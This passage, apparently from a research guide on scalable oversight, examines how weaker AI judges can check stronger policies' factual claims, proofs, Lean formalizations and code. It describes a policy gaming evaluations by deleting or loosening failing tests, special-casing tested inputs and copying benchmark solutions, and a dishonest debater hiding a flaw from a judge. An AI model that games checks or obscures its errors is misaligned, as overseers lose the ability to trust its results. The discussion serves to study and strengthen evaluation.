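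Smaller models were worse at verifying statements, and their ability to reject incorrect ones (TNR) fell more than their ability to accept correct ones (TPR). GPT-5.4 Nano declined to answer most questions about the obscure facts, but it declined less often when asked to verify them. An evaluator would see an ordinary verdict, with no sign that the judge didn't know the fact.

Plausible errors are also harder to catch. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain chart position in a given week. The models rejected a random top-ten song more often than the song that had held that position a week earlier or later. A database report could contain a similar error, such as last year's price or the limits of an earlier version.

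Judges also agree less with people about texts that require specialized knowledge. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested GPT-4o and four other models as judges using human-written criteria. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and general assistance, about 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. These figures are only rough evidence of how current judges perform on factual criteria, because the criteria included coherence as well as accuracy and the models are now old.

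Testing the judge's consistency would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4o gave the same score with and without worked examples about as often on biomedical summaries (69% of the time) as on news summaries (68%).

### Derived figures and repeated sources

A report often contains numbers that appear in none of its sources. Suppose a benchmark log lists median latencies of 20 milliseconds for an old database and 14 for a new one, and the report includes the claim that the new database cuts latency by 30%. The claim is correct, but a strict judge may reject it because "30%" isn't in the log. A lenient judge may accept it because both latencies are there, but would probably also accept 40%.

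*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* reports that arithmetic mistakes made up 43.2% of the verifier's errors on claims derived from math problems. It is better to have the judge copy out the two numbers and a program do the calculation. The judge then only has to decide whether they are the right numbers.

Agreement among sources can also mislead. If a vendor claims 99.999% uptime in a press release and nine websites repeat it, a judge that searches the web finds ten pages supporting the claim and none against it. But all ten rely on one measurement, which the vendor had a reason to inflate.

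The formula that Hossain and colleagues use for panels of judges also describes this case:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges or sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is the source of the figure of 3.5 for their ten judges, whose ρ was about 0.21. For ten copies of one press release, ρ is 1 and the effective number is 1. A weaker judge has no easy way to estimate ρ for web pages, but it can often answer a narrower question, such as whether the report cites a measurement by someone other than the vendor.

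### When the judge shares the policy's false belief

If the policy and the judge learned the same falsehood, the judge will accept it with full confidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where chance would give 33%. On the second set, they did so 42% of the time, where chance would give 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

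The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. Because the grader accepted errors it shared and rejected correct answers that differed from its own, it usually overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Adding a judge from another company may not help much. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. The correlation between frontier models and smaller open models was only 0.07, so a weaker judge may share fewer of the policy's mistakes than a stronger judge. But the open models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier models. The models were judging which of two responses was better, so the correlations could differ for judgments of factual accuracy.

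Human review has the same weakness if a person looks only at disagreements. Huang and colleagues tracked each test claim as an expert reviewed an agent's verdict on it. In 11.2% of cases the expert and the agent had both been wrong, and the expert corrected none of these errors. To find such errors, an evaluator has to check some of the claims everyone agrees on, using evidence that neither model produced. Davidson and colleagues point out that even search results increasingly contain text written by models.

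### Unsettled claims and misleading truths

Some claims can't be verified yet, such as a prediction that a new database will halve outages. A search may find opinions but can't settle the matter. Huang and colleagues label such claims "inconclusive", but their final scoring groups them with false claims. A rubric that did the same would penalize an honest forecast as heavily as an invented statistic. A weaker judge can more reliably check whether the report presents the claim as a forecast and states the assumptions behind it.

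True claims can also mislead, and splitting a report into claims makes this harder to see. Suppose the policy benchmarks a database 20 times and reports only the fastest run. The figure matches the log, so the claim passes, but a reader will expect the database to be faster than it usually is. The judge can catch this if the rubric has an item for the missing information, such as "gives the median of all 20 runs". Without such an item, the judge has to work out which omitted facts matter.

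### Checking the citations and latency figures in the database report

Item 4 of the example rubric requires each cited source to support its sentence. A weaker judge has a reasonable chance of verifying this if the evaluator fetches the documents and asks the judge about one sentence at a time, providing all the sources cited for that sentence. The judge's options should be "full support", "partial support", "contradicted", "no support" and "document unavailable". Only full support should count as a pass, and a person should review cases where a document is unavailable.

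The evaluator should also replace the single verdict with the share of cited sentences that their sources fully support, so that one wrong rejection doesn't fail a report with perfect citations. Judges tend to be lenient about support, so a person should review a sample of the accepted sentences as well as the rejected ones.

Item 5 requires the latency figures to be correct. The evidence is in the company's benchmark logs, so the judge can't check the figures by web search or from memory. A program can calculate the medians from the logs, but the judge then has to match each figure in the report to the right database, operation and unit. This matching still needs testing, because the report may give "14 milliseconds" as the write latency when the logs give it as the read latency.

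The logs must come directly from the company's servers. If the judge receives the policy's summary of them instead, it can check only that the report matches the summary, and it will miss an invented figure that appears in both.

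## Validity of reasoning

A report can get every figure right and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. An evaluator might try to catch this with the item "The reasoning is sound", but that item merges three requirements:

- *The final answer is right.* A judge with a reference answer only has to compare the two.
- *Each step follows* from the given facts, accepted knowledge or earlier steps. The judge has to examine every step.
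- *The argument as a whole supports the conclusion.* The judge has to notice what is missing, such as a case that the argument never considers.

An output can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 13/36 into 1/6. An argument can also be incomplete even if every calculation in it is correct. Someone might show that n² + n is even whenever n is even, and conclude that it is even for every whole number. The conclusion is true, but the argument doesn't cover odd numbers.

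A matching final answer is weakest as evidence of sound reasoning when there are few possible answers. Suppose 40% of a policy's arguments are sound and always lead to the right choice among three databases, while the unsound ones pick a database at random. The policy is then right 60% of the time, and a third of its right answers rest on unsound arguments. With a hundred possible answers, that share would be under 2%. However, real policies don't guess at random, and may recognize a problem or extrapolate from a few small cases, then write an argument that leads to the answer they already have.

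### Finding the first wrong step

In step-level checking, a judge reads an argument in order and either names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) includes a typical prompt. The judge sees the problem and the surrounding steps, but it must assess the current step using only what the argument has established so far. The prompt lists common errors, such as circular reasoning, in which an argument assumes what it sets out to prove.

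ProcessBench (2024) used to be the standard test of this skill, but a high score on it is no longer good evidence that a judge can check current policies. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, had the best result on ProcessBench, 78.3, but scored 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify* (2025). The newer test uses frontier models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics problems, and people spent over 500 hours labeling the steps. Many of its 29 judges were almost certainly weaker than the policies they checked, and apart from a few strong ones, the open models did worse than the closed ones. The problems were also harder, so stronger policies may explain only part of the drop.

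Checking a proof step by step can also make a judge too strict. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, a prompt that enforced step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Under this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many sound ones. The researchers suggest that the judges missed the proof's overall structure. For example, an author may state a claim early and prove it a page later, and a judge allowed to use only earlier steps will mark the claim as unjustified.

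### Grading whole proofs

Most recent tests require the judge to grade a complete proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems, with each proof graded by an expert from 0 to 7. The judge sees only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four categories, from incorrect to correct. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad chose the right category 50.2% of the time.

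Automatic graders can look much more accurate when researchers average their grades. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between human ratings and an automatic grader that had reference solutions and grading guidelines, although the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many errors in individual grades, so it helps researchers rank policies, but a high correlation is little evidence that the grade for any one proof is right.

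*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compared four smaller open models with two frontier models at judging proofs without a reference solution. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were worse mainly at catching errors. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

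When the judges missed errors, they often either repeated the flawed step and declared it valid, or invented the missing justification themselves and gave the proof credit for it. One prompt uses the second habit by asking the judge to repair the proof, then to fail it if the repair was more than trivial. The researchers combined this kind of specialized prompt with a general one in 12 calls, and accepted a proof only if at least eight calls approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, even though the researchers had tuned the prompts on a different model.

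A reference solution can close the accuracy gap between cheap and expensive judges. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof along with each candidate proof from IMO-GradingBench. On a sample of 200 candidates, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass/fail decision 87.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost about a hundred times as much. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The next table covers three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs, with TNRs calculated from the published precision and recall.

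| Judge | TPR | TNR | Share of accepted proofs that the human graders had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 90% | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 82% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 72% | 36.0% |
| Majority of the three | 91% | 84% | 25.6% |
| All three must accept | 78% | 93% | 14.5% |

Even when all three judges had to accept a proof, the human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. Grayzel's cheap judges are weaker only in comparison with more expensive judges, so these results don't show how the cheap judges would do against a policy better at mathematics than they are.

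A reference solution helps only a judge that can follow it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs of the six problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 proofs that deserved various grades. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 when given only the problem and the proof, and none reached 0.70 when also given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Some small models, including Qwen3-8B, did worse with the extra material. They often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

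Most of the errors were in the policy's favor. The researchers examined four models in detail, giving each the reference solution and marking scheme. Three graded too high, by an average of 1.35 to 2.24 points out of 7. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded too low by 0.69 points, and it was also the strictest of Grayzel's three judges.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced this leniency by having a model write a justification for every possible grade and then repeatedly score how fair each one was. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's grades went from 1.35 points too high to 0.34 too high, while Qwen3.5-27B's went from 1.73 points too high to 0.98 too low. The test used only 48 proofs, all with errors planted by people, so the exact figures may not carry over to a policy's own mistakes.

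*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for weaker judges. It collected over 5,000 proofs by leading models, with human verdicts, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them. The trained model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging whether a proof was correct and came close to GPT-5, though it was very probably worse at writing proofs than some of the models whose proofs it judged. Like the trained judges that Singh and colleagues studied, it may become less accurate as policies improve.

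All of these tests use competition problems with known solutions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that marking schemes written for each problem improve grading, but they are difficult to write without a known solution. Evaluators of new research or business advice usually have neither a known solution nor a marking scheme.

### Letting a program check every step

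Formal proof removes the need for a capable judge of the steps. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes both the theorem and the proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel could not have found the proof and cannot assess why a step is useful, but it doesn't need to do either to check that a step follows the rules. A more capable policy or a longer proof therefore does not make an invalid step harder to catch.

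The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how much this can achieve. The conjecture concerned polytopes, which generalize polygons to any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to travel between a polytope's two most distant corners is never more than some fixed polynomial in the dimension and the number of facets, or flat sides (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Kalai ran a public project on the problem in 2010, but it did not settle the conjecture. OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on November 24, 2026.

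In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. Nobody could check the result by examining the polytopes, because the smallest has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model that Huiberts consulted.

Some discoveries are easy to check without Lean. In 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial functions, fit into a single social media post. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the function is a counterexample because a certain determinant always equals −2, yet the function sends several points to the same place. Anyone who can calculate the determinant and evaluate the function can confirm this. But the research group Epoch AI points out that most open problems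 require a proof of a general statement, so there is no such object to check.

Formal checking can also find errors that experts have missed for decades. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean over 24 days. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record.

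The most serious one involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the proof dated from 1986 and relied on a claim that fails for one group. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

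The kernel can contain errors too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug. Lean's developers say they released a fix within an hour of receiving a report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to Lean's release notes (2026), an independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar had shown how one false proof could exploit separate bugs in both programs. In another case described by Lean, both programs accepted a false proof because of the same kind of mistake.

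A bug like this fails silently, because the kernel accepts the false proof just as it accepts a sound one. It is easier to fix than a model's blind spot, since the developers can correct a few lines of code and anyone can then recheck old proofs. An evaluator should still run a second checker and isolate both from other systems. A mathematician quoted by skybrian warns that a malicious Lean file can run arbitrary commands on the computer that opens it.

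### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a model still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the original claim.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from calculus: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A closed interval is a simple example of a compact set.) The paper gives three plausible Lean versions:

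- One is faithful. It adds the condition that the set is not empty, which the English sentence takes for granted.
- Another omits that condition and is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.
- The last is trivially true. It requires only that for each point x there is some point y where the function is at least as large, and y can simply be x.

Nobody can prove the false version, so any attempt will at least fail. The trivial version is more dangerous because it is easy to prove and the kernel will accept the proof, so an evaluator who counts accepted proofs would count it as a success.

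Smaller details can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that type has no negative values. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) therefore tells its judge to read each statement as Lean does and fail it if such a difference changes the meaning.

*AIProver* (2026) has a model compare the English statement with the formal one clause by clause. For every object, assumption, quantifier ("for all" or "there exists") and conclusion in the English, the model must find the part of the formal statement that expresses it. The model then checks the formal statement for anything that is not in the English, such as an extra assumption that makes the theorem easier to prove. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built a benchmark for this kind of comparison, with 460 items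 and 4,982 links between matching phrases. With such links, a person can see which phrase the judge flagged as changed, which a single verdict on the whole statement would not show.

A weaker judge is much better suited to making this comparison than to checking the proof. The formal proof of the classification has 43.1 million lines, and its main statement is a tiny fraction of that length. But the judge must also read every definition the statement uses, because if the definition of a simple group were wrong, the kernel could accept a valid proof of a different claim.

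An evaluator can fix the formal statement in advance, so that experts have to check it only once, however many models attempt it. Epoch AI, for example, writes each open problem in Lean and requires a model to prove either that statement or its negation. The kernel cannot check some properties of a solution at all. A participant in a Lean discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) considered 200 AI solutions to open problems, of which human graders had found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. The participant wrote that formalization could help separate the two groups but would not do much to show whether the solutions had proved anything interesting.

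### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Most arguments in reports are impossible to formalize because they rely on terms like "suitable" or "likely". One alternative is to have a critic point out a flaw, so that the judge only has to assess that objection. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this approach. When they tested debates between people with a human judge, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

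In the worst case, the author and the critic both know that the argument is flawed, but neither can say where. For example, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest author could still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into thousands of ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. At least one of those claims must be false, but neither the author nor the critic knows which.

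In this example, the judge can settle the question with the fast test. Without one, it has little evidence, because the critic fails to identify a wrong step whether the long argument is sound or flawed. Whether the judge accepts every argument in which the critic finds no specific flaw or rejects every argument that is long and hard to follow, it treats both kinds the same, so its balanced accuracy on these arguments is 50%. Checking random steps helps little, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge that examines 50 of them has a 5% chance of even looking at the wrong one.

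Breaking the argument into simpler pieces may not help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version simple enough for a person to judge may be far too long to write out. The debaters must then examine only a few pieces, and the flaw may be in one they skip. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, though later debate protocols try to reduce the dishonest side's advantage.

It is unclear how often this happens with ordinary rubrics. An evaluator can lower the risk by requiring the policy to state its main argument in a few numbered steps, since a judge can examine all of a ten-step argument. This works less well if the policy compresses several doubtful inferences into one step.

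### Checking the conclusion of the database report

Item 8 of the example rubric requires the conclusion to follow from the benchmarks. Suppose the policy has set out its argument like this:

1. Four fifths of the company's database operations are writes.
2. Database B had the lowest median write latency in the benchmarks.
3. The benchmarks resemble the company's normal workload.
4. Database B will therefore be the fastest for the company.
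5. The company should therefore move to database B.

A weaker judge can check steps 1 and 2 if it has the company's logs. Step 3 takes expertise to check, because a benchmark with little data and few simultaneous users could favor a database that slows down badly under a full load. Step 4 depends on step 3. Step 5 has a gap, because the fastest database may cost too much or fail too often. A judge that tends to repair arguments may come up with its own reasons why speed matters most, then accept the step as if the report had given them.

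The company's engineers can close this gap by choosing a decision rule before the policy starts work, such as taking the database with the lowest median write latency at peak load among those that cost less than $5,000 a month. A program can apply the rule to the logs and a price list, so the judge only has to check that the report recommends the same database. As with a Lean statement fixed in advance, the experts have to use their judgment when they choose the rule, and if they choose badly, the judge will approve a bad recommendation every time.

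If the engineers can't agree on a rule, the evaluator can at least test whether the judge uses the benchmarks by swapping the results of two databases throughout a sound report and leaving the recommendation unchanged. A judge that still accepts the conclusion is not verifying item 8. Rejecting the altered report is only weak evidence that the judge can verify the item, as with any planted error.

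The swap test can also keep giving good results after the judge has stopped catching the policy's own mistakes. A stronger policy is more likely to go wrong at step 3, where a wrong conclusion can still match every number in the report. Someone who knows databases therefore needs to read a sample of the reports the judge accepts, paying particular attention to the assumptions that connect the benchmarks to the company's use.

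## Correctness of code

A judge can check a program by running it, which it can't do with most arguments. If the program crashes or returns a wrong number, even a judge that couldn't have written it can see the failure. How much a successful run proves depends on the claim in the rubric item.

| Item | What settles it | Can a weaker judge decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | The compiler | Yes |
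| It passes the given tests | Running the tests | Yes |
| It behaves like an existing program | Comparing the two programs | Yes, for whatever the comparison covers |
| It meets its specification on every input | A formal proof or an expert's analysis | Rarely |
| It is secure | Expert analysis, including attempts to break in | It can confirm a hole, but not that there are none |
| It is easy to maintain | The people who will maintain it | In part |
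| The agent followed the project's rules while working | A record of the agent's actions | Often, if the record is complete |

For the first three items, the judge only has to run a program and read the result. A compiler's error message is just as easy to read when a more capable policy wrote the code.

The next three items depend on cases nobody has run, such as untested inputs, untried attacks, and changes programmers will make years later. A proof checker like Lean can settle the specification item for every input, but few projects have a precise enough specification. The last item concerns how the agent worked, which a judge can't learn by running the finished code.

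### Why tests miss rare bugs

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 triggers a bug. A random test misses the bug with probability 0.9999, so 500 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. A script with this bug would probably pass all 500 tests, and would then mishandle about 100 of every million orders.

| Inputs that trigger the bug | Chance that 500 random tests catch it | Random tests needed for a 95% chance |
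|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |

A test suite can therefore miss a larger share of faulty scripts as the policy improves, while the evaluator sees only that more scripts pass. If a weaker policy's bugs affect 1 input in 100 and a stronger policy's affect 1 in 10,000, the same 500 tests have a TNR of 99% on the first policy's faulty scripts and 5% on the second's. The remaining bugs do less damage on average, but they still matter if a single failure can cause serious harm.

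A well-chosen test can catch a rare bug. A programmer who suspects that the script mishandles orders without an address can check by running it on one such order. But choosing that test requires an idea of where the bug might be, and a weaker judge may lack the expertise to have one.

### How many wrong patches pass their tests

The best evidence on real test suites comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problem reports in open-source Python projects. The policy receives a report and the project's code, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that human experts vetted in 2024.

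The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests wanted to check one particular fix, not to tell every correct patch from every wrong one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break another part of the project unnoticed. The study examined 877 patches that had passed. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report its main counts in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 wrong patches (8%). Automatically generated tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix, but a different patch isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

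Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests. They first had GPT-5 write tests for code related to each patch, including lines that no test had reached. They then had it write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote new tests to reject those patches. The second step exposed far more errors than reaching extra lines did, because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does.

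In one task, a program had to send a password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were a number.

The top 30 agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

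In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were too strict at first because they required details of the developers' own fix, and the researchers had to correct them. Excluding those tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, 15% of the total. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were no better. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, where the best agent scored much lower, the stronger tests lowered scores by about as much.

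### Where the coding benchmarks stand now

Tests also reject correct patches. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the problem report never mentioned, and others checked features that nobody had asked for.

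Since OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, the 59.4% flaw rate is too high for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the 500, so a score far above 84% is suspicious. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. One likely reason is that models saw the answers in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

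In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' saved history.

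Artificial Analysis switched to the DeepSWE benchmark. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks, each with a handmade checker that tests what the program does, not how the policy wrote it. The switch moved OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis's index, so the choice of tests can determine which product looks better.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a newer benchmark, has 100 tasks. For nearly half of them, the grader had to accept alternative correct patches and reject lazy or adversarial ones. These controls have the same limits as other planted errors. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on the benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

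In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. An evaluator with a private test suite could benefit from keeping the same records.

### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, may reject a patch that passes every test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. All but 31 of the patches had passed SWE-bench's tests. The models that wrote the patches ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

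The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches without knowing which patches were human-written. Their projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% in this review. METR, which evaluates AI models, therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

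Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the problem, so the maintainers found errors that the tests had missed. But the comparison is harsh on the models because they could not revise their patches after a review, as human contributors usually can. The models are also more than a year old.

Experts approved 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so a judge measured against one expert on the item "The code is easy to maintain" may disagree without being wrong.

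Leaving maintainability out of the score can reverse a ranking. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks by a basic standard and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. When the score also covered design and taste, GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9% and Fable 5 to 29.1%. A biased judge of taste could therefore change which model leads.

A weaker judge is more useful if the maintainers write down what they want. The rule "New functions have a comment explaining their arguments" belongs to the Reading class, and a program can check rules about naming or line length.

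### Rebuilding a game from the finished program

For some coding tasks, the correct result already exists. Decompilation, for example, recreates source code from a compiled program. In a *matching* decompilation, the new source code must compile to the same machine code as the original. A program can compare the two byte by byte, and if they are identical, they will do the same thing on every input.

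Matching a game of moderate size used to take several volunteers years. In 2026, AI agents became good at it, which TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes partly to their having an answer to check against. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of using agents to rebuild a popular 2009 shooter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the game's functions now match the original exactly.

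The comparison can't show whether the other 17% is correct, because different machine code can still do the same thing. As a judge, it has a TNR close to 100% but a lower TPR. A policy could cheat by pasting the original machine code into the source, but a program can check for that too.

Source code that produces a match can still be unreadable, and it reproduces any bugs in the original. Matching also can't verify a port, a version for a different machine, because the port's machine code has to differ from the original's. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the administrator of decomp.dev, a site for such projects that announced its closure in October. The administrator acknowledged that AI can speed up the work significantly, but complained that people were racing to release "half-baked, barely-functional" ports. Someone has to play a port to find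 out whether it works.

### Finding bugs without running the code

A judge may have to assess code by reading it, either because it can't run the code or because no test covers the possible problem. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early attempt to train a model to do this. People created training examples by inserting bugs into code written by ChatGPT and writing the criticism a good reviewer would give. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

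More recent models still make mistakes of both kinds. The best judge in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues judged from a coding agent's record alone whether the agent had produced the requested result, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. In the debate experiments described earlier, judges often checked only the test cases that the policy or a critic had picked out.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives a rough idea of the false alarm rate, although the models reviewed tasks and their tests, not patches. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 of these to be broken, so about 13% of the flags were false alarms by their standard. When AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision, only 200 counted as broken.

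The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that checked too little. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the problem engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents could run the tests, but a successful run doesn't show what a test fails to check. Nobody did the same review of the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

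Having the judge supply an input that triggers the suspected bug can reduce false alarms. The evaluator can run the code on that input. If the code fails, and the specification clearly covers the input, the bug is real no matter how weak the judge is. If the code works, the evaluator can ignore the complaint.

Testing code is less reliable when the judge also decides what the correct output should be. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used model-written tests to filter proposed fixes. The filter kept only 20% of the fixes that were correct by the benchmark's standard, and fewer than half of the fixes it kept were correct by that standard.

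### When the policy changes the tests or writes code to fit them

A policy with access to the tests can get a high pass rate without doing the task. It can delete a failing test or make it less strict. It can also *special-case* the tests by writing code that recognizes the tested inputs and returns the expected answers.

An evaluator can prevent the first kind of cheating by running a clean copy of the tests on a machine that the policy can't change. They should also confirm that every test ran. Wu and colleagues describe an old setup for repairing the programming language PHP in which the patched software helped determine whether its own tests passed. Even without cheating, the software that reads the test results can be wrong. In another study in their review, correcting that software changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

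Special-casing requires a different remedy because the code does pass the tests. The evaluator can hide a second set of tests from the policy and compare the pass rates on the two sets. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, two older models could see one set of tests for 449 tasks but not a second set.

| Model | Patches that passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests | After revision: passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
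|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Across the two models, 44 more patches passed the visible tests after being revised in response to them. Assuming the patches that already passed did not change, 27 of these 44 failed the hidden tests, so the new passes were much less trustworthy than the original ones.

These failures don't prove that the models cheated, because an honest but incomplete fix can also pass one set of tests and fail another. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can include hidden tests that repeat the visible ones with different values. Code that special-cases the visible tests will fail these, while an incomplete fix will usually pass them and fail on situations the visible tests don't cover.

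A hidden test set stops being useful once the evaluator uses its results to choose among patches or reports them to the policy, because the policy's work will then start to fit those tests as well.

### Security and the project's rules

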